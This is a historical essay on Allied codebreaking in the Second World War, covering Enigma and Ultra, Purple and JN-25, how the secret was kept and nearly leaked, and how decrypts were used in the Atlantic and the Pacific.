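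Even with all its machines, codebreaking was cheap by the standards of the war. A bombe cost about £7,500 and a Spitfire fighter about £9,000. Smith finds nearly £12 million of spending on Bletchley Park and its work, less than the price of two large battleships. The true total was higher, but he thinks nobody can work it out, because other ministries paid many of the staff and officials hid some of the money.

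Ultra therefore required more than ideas. A rival who knew every idea behind it would still have needed to build the machines and find thousands of people to run them.

### From a radio signal to a general

In March 1943 Erwin Rommel, the German commander in Tunisia, radioed his plan to attack the British at Medenine. Deutsch says the plan reached the British general, Bernard Montgomery, the evening before the battle, at about the same time as it reached Rommel's superior in Italy. Accounts of Bletchley Park's routine describe the work needed to deliver such a message.

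1. A Y Service operator wrote down the coded signal, and the station sent it to Bletchley Park by teleprinter or motorcycle.
2. Codebreakers looked for a crib. They relied on indexes of earlier messages, including a punch-card section with about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians. From the crib they drew up a "menu", a set of wiring instructions for the bombe.
3. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, spent 35 to 50 minutes setting up the machine. When it stopped at a possible setting, one Wren wrote the setting down and another tested it.
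4. Once they had the key, the codebreakers' section, Hut 6, deciphered the message and passed it to Hut 3, where other staff translated and interpreted it.
5. Advisers from the armed services compared the message with an index of past decrypts and decided who should see it. This index was so valuable that staff photographed it from time to time and stored the copies under a library in Oxford, in case of an air raid.
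6. A special liaison unit received the result in an unbreakable cipher and gave the commander a single copy, which he had to return for destruction.

The third step explains why Bletchley Park wanted so many bombes. To cover every position of three rotors, the fastest drum had to turn 26 × 26 = 676 times. At about 100 turns a minute this took about seven minutes, and the Wrens needed another ten to change the drums for the next rotor order. A bombe that tried all 60 orders one at a time would have needed about 17 hours, and the Germans changed the key every day. Some menus let a machine try several orders at once, but Bletchley Park was attacking many networks every day. Running one bombe around the clock took ten operators.

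Most of this effort went into finding the day's key, so each message took less work to decrypt once someone had found it. By the spring of 1944, the US Navy needed twelve hours on average to find the U-boats' key. For the rest of the day, it could have a translation of a U-boat's message about twenty minutes after the U-boat sent it. In March 1944, Bletchley Park worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and Ratcliff reports that it solved the keys for over half of them.

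### What a German observer could have seen

A spy in the right place would have seen a good deal. Builders put up wooden huts and then concrete blocks around the mansion at Bletchley, a small railway town, and thousands of people came to work there. The listening stations needed aerials. At Arlington Hall, the army added two large operations buildings, barracks and a recreation centre, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023). In Dayton, hundreds of Waves lived in cabins on a hillside and marched to the factory.

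The Allies hid what these places were for rather than the places themselves, which was easier because wartime Britain and America were full of new military buildings that nobody would explain. Radio masts showed that the British were listening to German signals, but the Germans had always expected that and had adopted Enigma because of it. A punch-card company's orders for electrical parts would have surprised nobody. The Dayton company openly made bomb fuses and shell casings, and the Waves told townspeople that they were learning to use special accounting machines. A few hundred motor-driven machines, spread over several sites, would not have stood out in a wartime country's electricity use. An observer would have expected to see almost all of this even if Enigma had been secure, so it was very weak evidence that Enigma had been broken.

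Insiders were a greater danger, and managers divided the work so that few of them could explain it. *U.S Navy WAVES on Top Secret Duty in America's Heartland* (Arevalo, 2024) describes how small groups in Dayton worked in separate locked rooms guarded by marines. One group might wire one side of a bombe wheel and another group the other side. An engineer had the Waves use wires in 28 colours, so that the number of colours would not match the alphabet and reveal the machine's purpose. Sue Eskey, one of the Waves, still noticed that she was soldering 26 wires and guessed that they stood for letters, but she told nobody.

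The sailors who tested the finished machines knew little more. On 28 May 1943 Phil Bochicchio set up a bombe using a menu sent from Washington, and after twenty minutes it produced a printout he could not interpret. He got the same result when he ran it again, and so did a colleague on a second machine. Their commander did not understand the printout either, but had it sent to Washington. Bochicchio learned months later that it had helped break a U-boat message about refuelling at sea.

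The British also disguised the source of their intelligence. In April 1940 as few as 30 officers outside Bletchley Park and the secret service knew that it came from codebreaking. Other readers received decrypts disguised as agents' reports, some of them attributed to an invented master spy called Boniface. Viscount Camrose, who owned the *Daily Telegraph*, found out that Boniface was a cover for codebreaking and kept the secret out of his papers.

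Germany had almost no reliable observer in Britain to notice such slips. The British had caught German spies and used them to send false reports, in an operation called Double Cross. Deutsch thinks Ultra was vital to exploiting these agents, so codebreaking helped protect its own secrecy. The Soviet Union was better informed because John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley Park, was secretly passing decrypts to Moscow.

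The precautions were not perfect. In February 1945 the magazine *CHESS* reported that a team from Bletchley Park had beaten Oxford University by eight games to four, and printed a photograph of the team with their names. The players included some of the best in Britain, and a curious reader might have wondered why they were in an obscure railway town. But the magazine did not mention ciphers, and the building work did not reveal them.

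### How the silence lasted

Thousands of people who had worked on Ultra went home in 1945, and hardly any of them talked about it. Many knew only their own task and had little to reveal. An officer at Nebraska Avenue had told the Waves in the school chapel that talking would be treason and that they would be shot for it. The navy reminded them of their oath when they left. Joseph Desch, who designed the American bombe, never told his family what he had done. Eskey kept quiet for nearly fifty years after the war, until she found a bombe on display in a Washington museum beside a photograph of herself.

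The lack of papers also helped keep the secret. Commanders had returned their copies, and former staff told Deutsch that the authorities destroyed many other records in 1945 or 1946. Historians who worked from what remained sometimes repeated the cover stories the Allies had invented to mislead the Germans.

Before 1974, books and articles, usually French or German, had already claimed that the Allies had read Enigma, but they mixed this with doubtful stories and few people took notice. A Polish book of 1967 reported that young Polish cryptologists had solved the machine. Ratcliff recounts that German veterans dismissed this as "wishful thinking" and that historians did not follow it up. Kahn's history of codebreaking, published the same year, used the word Ultra only once, and Kahn apparently took it for another name for the work on Japanese ciphers. Bonatz, the former German naval intelligence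 chief, had talked with Allied specialists after the war and took their silence as evidence that they had not broken Enigma, because he was sure they would have boasted about it.

Bertrand's French account followed in 1973. By then several English-language writers were close to publishing, and the British government was struggling to control the story. It let Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution and security of Ultra, publish *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. He wrote largely from memory and made many mistakes, which provoked better-informed colleagues to speak up. Several others had already reported that the Allies had broken Enigma, but his book was the first account that people widely believed, because he was an insider with official permission.

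### Why governments wanted it

In 1977, Deutsch gave several reasons for the long silence. The reason people offered most often was that the Soviet Union might improve its ciphers if it learned how much the Allies had been able to read. Moscow already knew some of this from Cairncross, but may not have known how far the methods reached. Officials also feared that Germans would use Ultra as an excuse for losing the war, and that critics would accuse Britain and America of withholding it from an ally.

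According to a popular explanation, other countries also went on using Enigma or similar machines after the war, some of which Britain had supplied, and Britain wanted to keep reading their messages. The evidence for the general motive is good. Johnson reports that by mid-1946 nearly half of the US Army's finished codebreaking intelligence came from French communications, so the victors were certainly reading the messages of countries other than the Soviet Union. Britain's own wartime cipher machine also derived from Enigma, and Smith describes how a new system, Rockex, was developed to replace it.

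The evidence for the story about foreign Enigmas is much weaker. Deutsch does not list it among his reasons, and Smith does not mention it in his account of the secrecy. To confirm it, a historian would need records showing which governments had the machines and whether Britain read their traffic. The French intercepts do not show that France was using anything like Enigma.

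## Purple, JN-25 and the warnings Japan dismissed

In May 1941 a German official told Japan's ambassador in Berlin that the United States was reading the telegrams of the Japanese embassy in Washington. He was right, and American codebreakers then read the telegrams in which the Japanese discussed his warning. Over the next two years an American newspaper came close to revealing that the US Navy had read Japanese battle plans, and American fighters shot down Japan's most famous admiral on a flight they were unlikely to have found by chance. Japan changed many of its codes during the war, but the Americans never lost the ability to read its main diplomatic and naval systems for long.

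### How the Americans rebuilt Purple

Purple, the machine that protected Japan's most important diplomatic telegrams, connected two electric typewriters through a plugboard and a set of switches. A clerk typed the message on one typewriter and the other printed the cipher text. The machine split the alphabet into two groups. Six letters went through one switch with 25 positions, which moved one step with each letter typed, so their substitutions repeated after 25 letters. The other twenty went through three banks of switches that moved at different speeds, so theirs repeated only after 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 letters.

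The US Army's Signal Intelligence Service had largely solved an older Japanese cipher machine, Red, before Purple replaced it in February 1939. The change nearly ended Washington's ability to read Tokyo's diplomatic messages, according to Bigelow, an army historian. Frank Rowlett led the daily work on Purple under William Friedman, the service's chief cryptanalyst, and Japanese mistakes gave the team cribs (known or likely plaintext), according to the NSA. On 20 September 1940, after about eighteen months, a 27-year-old statistician named Genevieve Grotjan found a pattern in several messages that enabled the team to solve the machine.

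Leo Rosen, the team's engineer, had realised that ordinary telephone switches could do what the Japanese machine did. He built a copy without having seen the original, and it began deciphering telegrams on 27 September, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Purple Analog #1 Started Decryption* (2023). The largest surviving piece of a real Purple machine came from the wreckage of the Japanese embassy in Berlin in 1945, according to the NSA's *Top-View of the PURPLE machine*.

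Purple is therefore a better example than Enigma of an advance that depended mainly on ideas. The team worked from intercepted telegrams, without a spy's documents or a captured machine, and the telephone parts it used were easy to buy. Using the advance still took radio stations, translators and clerks. From November 1940, the army processed telegrams from even-numbered days and the navy processed those from odd-numbered days.

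At first the advantage was purely passive. In the spring of 1941 the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, was holding secret talks with Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state. On 7 May Nomura brought a statement from his foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, and admitted that many things in it were wrong. Hull replied that Nomura might as well not deliver it. The Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor* (1977), an official history that American cryptanalysts began in 1944, reports that Hull had already seen the text in a decrypt.

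### JN-25 and the decision at Midway

The Japanese navy's main code, which the Americans called JN-25, used books instead of a machine. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and found a five-digit number. He then disguised it by adding a random number, called an additive, from a second book, without carrying. *JN-25 fact sheet* (Sinclair, 2004), a summary of US Navy records, reproduces an example in which the codebook number for the aircraft carrier *Kaga* was 01905 and the additive was 00989, so the clerk sent 01884. The receiver subtracted the additive and looked up the result.

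One captured additive book had 500 pages of 100 numbers each, and a busy navy would use the same stretch of it many times. Every number in the codebook was a multiple of three, so a codebreaker who lined up ten messages that shared an additive could test her guesses at it. Subtracting the right additive gives ten multiples of three. Subtracting a typical wrong one gives a multiple of three only about a third of the time, so its chance of passing all ten tests is about 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

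After removing the additives, the codebreakers still had to work out what each codebook number meant, and the code had room for 33,333 of them. The Americans recovered these meanings one at a time, so for long periods they could read only parts of JN-25 messages. Finding an Enigma key, by contrast, let codebreakers read everything sent on that key.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers could read very little of JN-25 in time to be useful. Intercepts reached Washington by ship, and one officer there recalled being at least two months behind. The diplomatic messages decrypted from Purple also gave no timely warning. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, later wrote that they had made no reference to Hawaii until a last message, which reached the Americans the day after the attack.

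By April 1942 a navy team in a basement at Pearl Harbor, led by Joseph Rochefort, could translate parts of some Japanese messages within hours, according to Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025). In May the messages pointed to a large operation against a place the Japanese called AF. Rochefort's team thought AF was Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific. To check, the Americans had Midway announce in an uncoded message that its fresh-water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water.

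*A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 1993) recounts that the decrypts also contained the Japanese order of battle and timetable. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, could therefore resist people in Washington who wanted to use his ships elsewhere. According to the NSA, he knew that the attack would begin on 3 June and had his carriers waiting. Japan lost four aircraft carriers. Marshall wrote that without the decrypts the American ships would almost certainly have been some 3,000 miles out of place, and Nimitz gave codebreaking a "major share of the credit". Midway is thus stronger evidence than most battles for the value of codebreaking, although the fleet's pilots still had to find and sink the carriers.

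A Japanese delay also helped the codebreakers. The Japanese navy had printed a new JN-25 codebook in July 1941 and planned to introduce it around 1 May 1942, but did not do so until 28 May. If the change had come on time, Rochefort's team would have been starting on an unfamiliar book during the weeks when Japan was transmitting the Midway messages.

### The German warning of 1941

Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, reported the German warning to Tokyo on 3 May 1941. His visitor, whose name the American translators spelled "STAAMAA", was probably the diplomat Heinrich Stahmer. The visitor said that a fairly reliable German intelligence organisation had established that the US government was reading Nomura's coded messages, and he asked for drastic steps. Oshima found the claim plausible, partly because the Germans themselves were reading Japanese codes.

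On 5 May Tokyo asked Nomura whether he suspected anything. He replied the same day that everyone who looked after the codes took the strictest precautions, and asked for details. Tokyo had none because the Germans refused to reveal their evidence. On 20 May Nomura reported that he had discovered the Americans were reading some Japanese codes, though he did not know which. He promised to explain by courier how he had found out.

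American codebreakers translated Tokyo's question on the day it was sent and Nomura's report of his discovery the day after. They handled at least one telegram in this exchange with unusual care. Its decrypt, which the NSA released in 2013, carries a note that only two copies existed, one for the navy's head of communications and one for the army's chief signal officer.

Tokyo responded by restricting access to the code. On 7 May it ordered the embassies in Washington, Bangkok and Rome to follow new regulations for their cipher machines. The Americans translated the telegram the same day. On 8 May it told the Washington embassy that only one official, Counsellor Iguchi, could handle its most secret code, however long or urgent the messages were. His colleague Wakasugi protested that one recent telegram had occupied six men for six hours. He asked to use three clerks again and to borrow a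 fourth from Chicago, and a few days later he warned that the staff would fall ill.

These measures might have stopped a dishonest clerk, but they were useless against someone solving the machine from intercepted telegrams. None of the telegrams in this exchange ordered a test of whether an outsider could break the cipher that way. Japan was still using it in September 1944, and by then Oshima's reports of his talks with Hitler had become the Americans' main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe.

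### The *Chicago Tribune* story

On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported on its front page that the US Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. The story, by *Tribune* reporter Stanley Johnston, listed the ships in each part of the Japanese force. It did not mention codebreaking, but its details matched a secret naval dispatch. An investigators' report of 15 June, which the National Security Archive has published, found that newspapers in Washington, New York and San Francisco had also carried the information.

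President Roosevelt wanted marines to occupy the *Tribune*'s building, according to History News Network. Officials were less sure that anyone had broken a rule. The wartime censorship office called the story a borderline case, and Johnston had never signed the navy's full commitment to submit his work to censors, as National Security Archive documents show. The government still took the case to a grand jury in August.

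The prosecution drew new attention to the secret. Time's *Navy v. Tribune* said that the *Tribune* had obviously given nothing away by telling Japan where its own ships had been, and that the government had not explained what secret was at stake. An attentive reader could have worked out that the secret was codebreaking. Prosecutors could not show that the story had done harm without telling the jurors about the codebreaking. The jury refused to indict, and its records stayed sealed until 2016, as Rosenberg-Douglas (2017) reported in the *Tribune*.

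There is no good evidence that anyone in Tokyo noticed. Back to Normandy, a hobbyists' timeline, reports that the Japanese navy changed its codes on 14 August, a week after the grand jury made headlines, but calls a connection unproven. The dates fit a routine change better than a reaction to the news. The previous codebook took ten months to get from the printer into use, so the navy could hardly have produced another in response to the headlines, though it might have brought forward one that was ready. It was also reorganising JN-25 that month, giving groups of users their own books and moving the traffic of three other codes into the system. The American landing on Guadalcanal on 7 August may also have worried the navy, since troops can capture codebooks.

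### Yamamoto's last flight

In April 1943 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, planned a one-day tour of bases around Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. According to HistoryNet, his staff wanted messengers to deliver the itinerary, but the Eighth Fleet's headquarters trusted JN-25 and sent it by radio. *Operation Vengeance* (Cox, 2018) recounts that several American stations picked up the message on 14 April. Four days later American fighters intercepted and shot down Yamamoto's aircraft.

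This was the riskiest kind of active use, because a patrol was unlikely to meet one particular aircraft by chance so far from its base. American commanders also had trouble keeping their own people quiet. Army investigators questioned Major John Mitchell that September about a complaint that he had told a reporter how Yamamoto died, according to NCISA History's *Security of Ultra Secret Information* (2019).

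The Japanese navy kept using JN-25 after Yamamoto's death. Sinclair records a large changeover of codebooks on 5 August 1943, but that was nearly four months later, which is slow for an emergency measure. The navy had also modified the code on 1 April, less than two weeks before it sent out the itinerary, and officers who knew this may have felt safer than they were. It is hard to establish what they concluded afterwards, partly because Japanese officials burned many military records in August 1945.

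### Routine changes and changes made out of suspicion

Japan made some code changes on a schedule, so a change soon after an embarrassing event was not necessarily a reaction to it. The reasons for several changes are fairly clear.

| Date | Change | Likely reason | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | New rules for diplomatic cipher machines | Suspicion of a leak | Tokyo sent them two days after asking Nomura about the German warning | Department of Defense |
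| May 1942 | New JN-25 codebook | Routine | The navy had printed it ten months earlier | Sinclair |
| August 1942 | Changes to JN-25 | Probably routine | They coincided with a wider reorganisation | Sinclair |
| Early 1943 | Changes to JN-25 | Suspicion of capture | The submarine I-1 had sunk in shallow water off Guadalcanal | Cox |
| 1 April 1943 | Changes to JN-25 | Routine | The navy made such changes periodically | HistoryNet |
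| About 1943 | New code for military attachés worldwide | Suspicion of theft | American agents had secretly searched Japanese offices in Portugal | NSA |

When Japan changed its codes out of suspicion, it seems to have feared each time that someone had stolen, captured or leaked them. None of these changes was clearly a response to the possibility that an enemy had solved a code by analysis. The change to the attaché code also shows what Japan could have achieved by replacing Purple. The Americans had been reading the old attaché code, but they still could not read the new one more than a year after the change. The agents who searched the Portuguese offices worked for the OSS, the American wartime spy agency, and had not told the codebreakers about the search.

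### Why the warnings had so little effect

The telegrams about the German warning do not mention an explanation often given in popular accounts, that the Japanese thought their language too difficult for foreign codebreakers. HistClo's *World War II*, an enthusiast's website, includes it among its explanations but cites no Japanese document. Japanese officials also had reason to know that foreigners could read their codes, because Herbert Yardley, a former American codebreaker, had written about doing so in a 1931 book.

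Japanese trust in the code systems themselves is better documented. When news of a trip by Matsuoka leaked in early 1941, Tokyo assured Oshima that its diplomatic messages were secure. The official American history describes the diplomats' "blind trust in the security of their codes", but adds that diplomats of every nation, including the United States, were equally impressed by codes.

This trust was not complete. Oshima suspected his German and Italian colleagues of reading Japanese codes, and wanted embassies to paraphrase messages before showing them to either ally, which would have denied them exact cribs. Later in May 1941 Matsuoka told officials not to send a message in code if the enemy already knew its contents, according to a passage of the official history reposted in the blog post *Chinese Ambassador to Germany* (louis4j4sheehan4esquire, 2009). The foreign ministry evidently understood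 how a crib could expose a code, but it seems not to have asked whether an enemy with enough cribs could reconstruct the machine.

Nobody in this episode appears to have had the job of assuming that the cipher had been broken. Tokyo asked Nomura to investigate, although his staff were under suspicion and he had no means of testing the cipher. The US Navy was more pessimistic about its own codes. When it reviewed the records of a Pearl Harbor inquiry in late 1944, the memorandum *Record of Proceedings of Pearl Harbor Court of Inquiry* advised against publishing the exact text of old American coded messages, because Japan presumably had the enciphered versions and could use the published text as cribs.

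Poor coordination made it harder for Japan to learn from a warning. The foreign ministry, the navy and the army's attachés used different systems, so a warning about diplomatic telegrams gave the navy no direct reason to examine JN-25. Nomura complained in October 1941 that the foreign ministry and the navy coordinated badly, according to a later volume of the Department of Defense history. It is unclear whether the navy's code specialists ever heard about the German warning, even though Nomura was an admiral.

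Replacing a code was also a large job. One captured copy of the codebook introduced in May 1942 is numbered 1225, which suggests that the navy had to deliver well over a thousand copies to ships and bases across the Pacific. Everyone exchanging messages needed the new book before it took effect. This helps explain why a planned change could run four weeks late, and why the navy would have wanted strong evidence before ordering an unplanned one. The work involved is a weaker excuse for keeping Purple, because far fewer offices used it, although each new machine needed a trusted escort.

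### How Japan's case differed from Germany's

German specialists repeatedly examined Enigma and found real weaknesses, but their superiors did little about them. Japan's response to the 1941 warning included no technical study. The warning was also plainer than most of those Germany received. An ally told Japan which government was reading which ambassador's messages, and the ambassador then partly confirmed it.

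The Japanese navy was better protected in one way, because each new set of JN-25 books slowed the Americans down, whether or not anyone in Tokyo was suspicious. But the underlying system stayed the same, so the methods the Americans had developed in 1940 and 1941 still worked on each new version.

The evidence about Germany and Japan also differs. After the war the Allies questioned German cryptographers at length about what they had believed. Much of what is known about Tokyo's reaction in 1941 comes from telegrams that the Americans decrypted, which did not include conversations in Tokyo or the letter that Nomura sent by courier. Japanese officials may have been more worried than the decrypts suggest.

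### Marshall's letters to Dewey

In September 1944 Marshall feared that the American presidential election would expose the secret. Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, could attack Roosevelt over Pearl Harbor, and the best evidence about the attack there came from Purple. On 25 September Marshall wrote to Dewey, asking him to stop reading unless he would keep the letter's contents to himself. Dewey stopped when he saw the word "cryptograph". He told the officer who delivered the letter that he already knew the Americans had read Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor and that at least two were still in use, according to HistoryNet.

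Marshall tried again two days later and allowed Dewey to discuss anything he had learned from other sources. He explained that Japan was still using the codes from the time of Pearl Harbor, and that American submarines were sinking so many Japanese ships largely because decrypts revealed when and where convoys would sail. He warned that the least suspicion in Tokyo could end this advantage almost at once, and Dewey kept the secret.

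The letters show how far the secret had already spread. Dewey had no official reason to know it. Marshall believed that someone in the armed services had told him, according to a memo by Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR ‘hated’ foe Thomas Dewey*. Marshall also complained that a congressman named Harness had recently made a speech that would clearly suggest to the Japanese that the Americans were reading their codes. By 1944 enough people knew the secret that keeping it depended on Japan failing to hear what they said or failing to believe it.

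Magic became public much sooner than Ultra. In September 1945 newspapers as far away as New Zealand reported that codebreaking had led to Yamamoto's death (N.Z. Press Association, *Yamamoto's End*). That December a congressional committee investigating Pearl Harbor released Marshall's correspondence with Dewey. The printed version of the second letter also mentions that the Americans had gone on to break German codes, but it does not name Enigma. The public did not learn about Ultra until Winterbotham's book came out nearly thirty years later.

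## The Atlantic convoys: using decrypts and losing them

In the Battle of the Atlantic, German U-boats tried to cut off Britain's supplies by sinking merchant ships. For long periods, Bletchley Park read the U-boats' Enigma traffic, and the B-Dienst, the German navy's signals intelligence service, read the cipher that the British and American navies shared for organising convoys. Neither side knew how much the other was reading.

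*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) describes the battle from the British, American and German sides. Patrick Beesly was deputy head of the Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room during the war, Kenneth Knowles ran its American counterpart, and Jürgen Rohwer was a historian who had served in the German navy.

U-boats hunted in groups. Dönitz's headquarters ordered a line of boats across the route it expected a convoy to take, and the first boat to sight the convoy called in the others by radio. If Bletchley Park read the order in time, the Admiralty could send the convoy round the end of the line. Dönitz moved his lines so often that a decrypt more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background. In October 1941 the Allies steered convoy SC 48 away from a new patrol line, but a U-boat on its way to join the line came across the convoy by chance,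 and the group sank nine ships.

### The rules for acting on a decrypt

Rerouting a convoy reveals little about codebreaking, because convoys change course for many reasons. Attacks based on decrypts are more likely to expose it, and by 1944 the Allies had detailed rules for them. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) applied to the Pacific and Asia, and the rules for Europe were very similar.

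- Only named officers could read Ultra, normally at the headquarters of an army or above. Each signed a form, and lost access on leaving the post.
- The special liaison units that delivered Ultra, or their American equivalents, also advised commanders on security.
- Nobody could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed without first sending reconnaissance or arranging some other suitable cover.
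- Orders to lower units could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship known only from Ultra.
- "Momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

The Admiralty kept its own system for distributing decrypts because it could not put a liaison unit on every admiral's ship, according to USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar review by the American board that oversaw codebreaking. The US Navy gave its commanders in the Atlantic estimates of U-boat positions that seemed to come from direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several stations. Knowles recalled that only three people on the fleet's headquarters staff handled Ultra.

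The second source was sometimes real evidence that nobody would have understood without Ultra. When German jets began operating in the west, Allied listeners noticed that ordinary fighters took off at the same times as the jets but stayed in the rear. Decrypts showed that the fighters were guarding the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. Intelligence staff could then pass on this explanation as a guess based on the radio evidence. Commanders could also hide an attack among many others. Allied aircraft were bombing villages behind the front every day, so a village where a German division was assembling could be added to the next list of targets.

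Some Americans thought the rule about momentary advantages was too strict. A paper by STANCICC (1946), an American committee on communications intelligence, records their argument that nobody can know beforehand whether an advantage will be temporary, and that a tactical success may have large strategic effects. They preferred to let the officer in charge weigh the gain against the risk.

Secrecy also made orders less persuasive, because the people sending them could not explain the reasons. Early in 1943 the Allies routed a convoy of fuel tankers south of the Azores to avoid U-boats. The escort commander took it north instead, to refuel in calmer water, and ran into the U-boats. Knowles remembered that only two tankers reached port.

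### Good cover and thin cover

The Allies followed the reconnaissance rule fairly well in the Mediterranean, where decrypts revealed when supply ships would sail for Rommel's army in North Africa. Meyer reports that aircraft made sightings before the attacks, which gave the Germans another explanation for their losses. But HistoryNet quotes a message in which the German air force in Tunisia concluded that someone had betrayed the course of two convoys, because Allied warships had appeared where nobody had seen any for weeks. The Germans suspected traitors, perhaps in the Italian high command. The Allies decrypted this message, so Ultra also gave them some warning of whether Ultra was in danger.

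The British had a weaker cover story in 1941, after they sank the battleship *Bismarck*. Germany had sent out tankers and supply ships to support her cruise, and *The Atlantic Operation of the Bismarck-Prinz Eugen Battlegroup* describes them leaving for waiting positions in mid-May. Beesly says that decrypted instructions to U-boats enabled the British to sink or capture seven of these ships. A newspaper report that June, *Bismarck's Supply Vessels*, repeated an Admiralty statement that British forces had "encountered" three supply ships and an armed trawler. Chance encounters were believable at first, since much of the fleet had just been hunting the *Bismarck*, but became less believable with each further ship. The German navy's inquiry that autumn still cleared Enigma.

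The Americans took a bigger risk later in the war. Decrypts showed that a group of U-boats would meet a submarine tanker to refuel in a remote part of the South Atlantic. Knowles had only a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial direction-finding fix as cover, but he ordered the attack. He recalled that it sank the tanker and two other U-boats. His British counterpart, Rodger Winn, messaged him, "Too true to be good". The captain of a U-boat that escaped questioned the security of German communications, but his superiors dismissed the idea. Knowles thought the results justified the risk, though he could not have known beforehand how the Germans would react.

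### The story about Coventry

According to a popular story, Churchill learned from Enigma decrypts that German bombers would attack Coventry on 14 November 1940, but did nothing to protect the city because he wanted to keep Ultra secret. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, traces the story to three books, beginning with Winterbotham's.

The surviving records contradict the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect the codebreaking secret. Churchill's biographer Gilbert (2008) found that decrypts on 12 November revealed a coming raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but not its target. Air Intelligence listed five possible areas, all in London or the south-east. A captured German pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts doubted him because they had more recent information pointing to London. On the afternoon of the 14th,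 Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest intelligence. He turned back because he expected an attack on London, and spent much of the evening on the roof of the Air Ministry waiting for it.

The government also acted on what it knew. An Air Staff note in the National Archives' *Moonlight Sonata and Operation Cold Water* sets out a plan to jam the Germans' navigation beams, attack their airfields and concentrate fighters and guns against the raiders. The orders went out at three in the morning on the 14th, before anyone knew the target. Once the beams pointed to Coventry, British fighters patrolled over the city and bombers attacked the airfields in France. These measures failed, and the raid killed 507 people. A prisoner had named Coventry in advance, so the story is right that there was a warning, but defending the city because of it would not have endangered Ultra.

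### Ten months without the U-boats' messages

The British could no longer read Atlantic U-boat messages after the beginning of February 1942, when the U-boats there began using their own cipher, Triton, and an Enigma with a fourth rotor. The three-rotor naval Enigma drew its rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 336 rotor orders and about 5.9 million rotor settings to test. The fourth rotor had 26 positions, which raised the total to about 154 million. Bletchley Park knew the new rotor's wiring, but its bombes were far too slow for a search of that size.

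Nobody in Germany had discovered that the British were reading Enigma, but the switch to a separate cipher hurt the Allies as much as a discovery would have. Rohwer attributes the separate cipher to growing radio traffic. U-boat messages had risen from an average of 192 a day in 1939 to 473 in 1941, and would reach 1,200 in 1942, so the navy wanted fewer messages on the same settings. General worries about security also played a part, and led the navy to prepare improvements to the machine.

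The Allies could still read Hydra, an older naval cipher in which German escort ships reported taking U-boats in and out of port, and another cipher that the German navy used to train new crews in the Baltic. Winn and Knowles therefore knew roughly how many U-boats were at sea, but once a boat reached the Atlantic they had to rely on direction-finding, sightings and their knowledge of Dönitz's habits.

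Captured papers enabled Bletchley Park to read U-boat messages again. On 30 October 1942 British sailors boarded U-559 as it was sinking in the eastern Mediterranean, and two of them drowned while recovering its documents. These included the current edition of a codebook that U-boats used to shorten weather reports to a few letters before enciphering them.

1. German weather stations on shore had only three-rotor machines. U-boats therefore sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the new machine work like the old one.
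2. The shore stations repeated the weather information in another cipher, which the British could read.
3. With the captured codebook, Bletchley Park could turn that information back into the letters the U-boat had probably enciphered. This gave it a crib.
4. Its existing bombes could use the crib to find the settings of the three ordinary rotors. For other messages that day, the codebreakers then had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth.

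Bletchley Park began reading Triton again in December. In 1977 Rohwer could only guess that papers from U-559 had helped, because the British had not yet released the records.

The method depended on the weather codebook, and on 10 March 1943 the Germans replaced it with a new edition. The British feared another long blackout, but they found cribs in other short signals, such as reports of convoy sightings, and recovered in about ten days. Rohwer considers this recovery Bletchley Park's greatest success of the war. He attributes the crisis to the arrival of the fourth rotor, but Ratcliff and most later historians date the rotor's arrival to February 1942. Here too a new codebook edition nearly ended the British advantage, though the Germans did not know how much the British depended on the old one.

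A change of tactics had a similar effect in the second half of 1944, when U-boats went back to operating alone and many got the schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesel engines underwater. They sent fewer messages and aircraft saw them less often. Beesly says that information from decrypts, direction-finding and aircraft all fell alarmingly. Some U-boats also had their own ciphers, which the Allies could not break quickly enough to be useful.

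### The convoy cipher that Germany read

The Allies' own weak point was Naval Cipher No. 3, which they introduced in 1941 for British and American ships in the Atlantic. Like Japan's JN-25, it used a codebook and additives. The US Navy history *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* reports that the Germans had obtained copies of the basic book. With the book, they could read parts of messages when only three messages, and sometimes two, used the same stretch of additives. The Allies made this easy by sending too much traffic in the cipher, much of it in standard forms such as sailing announcements and position reports.

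The Naval Historical Society of Australia says that by December 1942 the B-Dienst was reading 80 percent of the messages in this cipher. Extra British precautions stopped it from reading them from 15 December until February 1943. After that, it sometimes read an order to a convoy ten or twenty hours before the convoy was due to carry it out. But most decrypts came too late to help the U-boats. Rohwer estimates that only 6 to 10 percent arrived in time.

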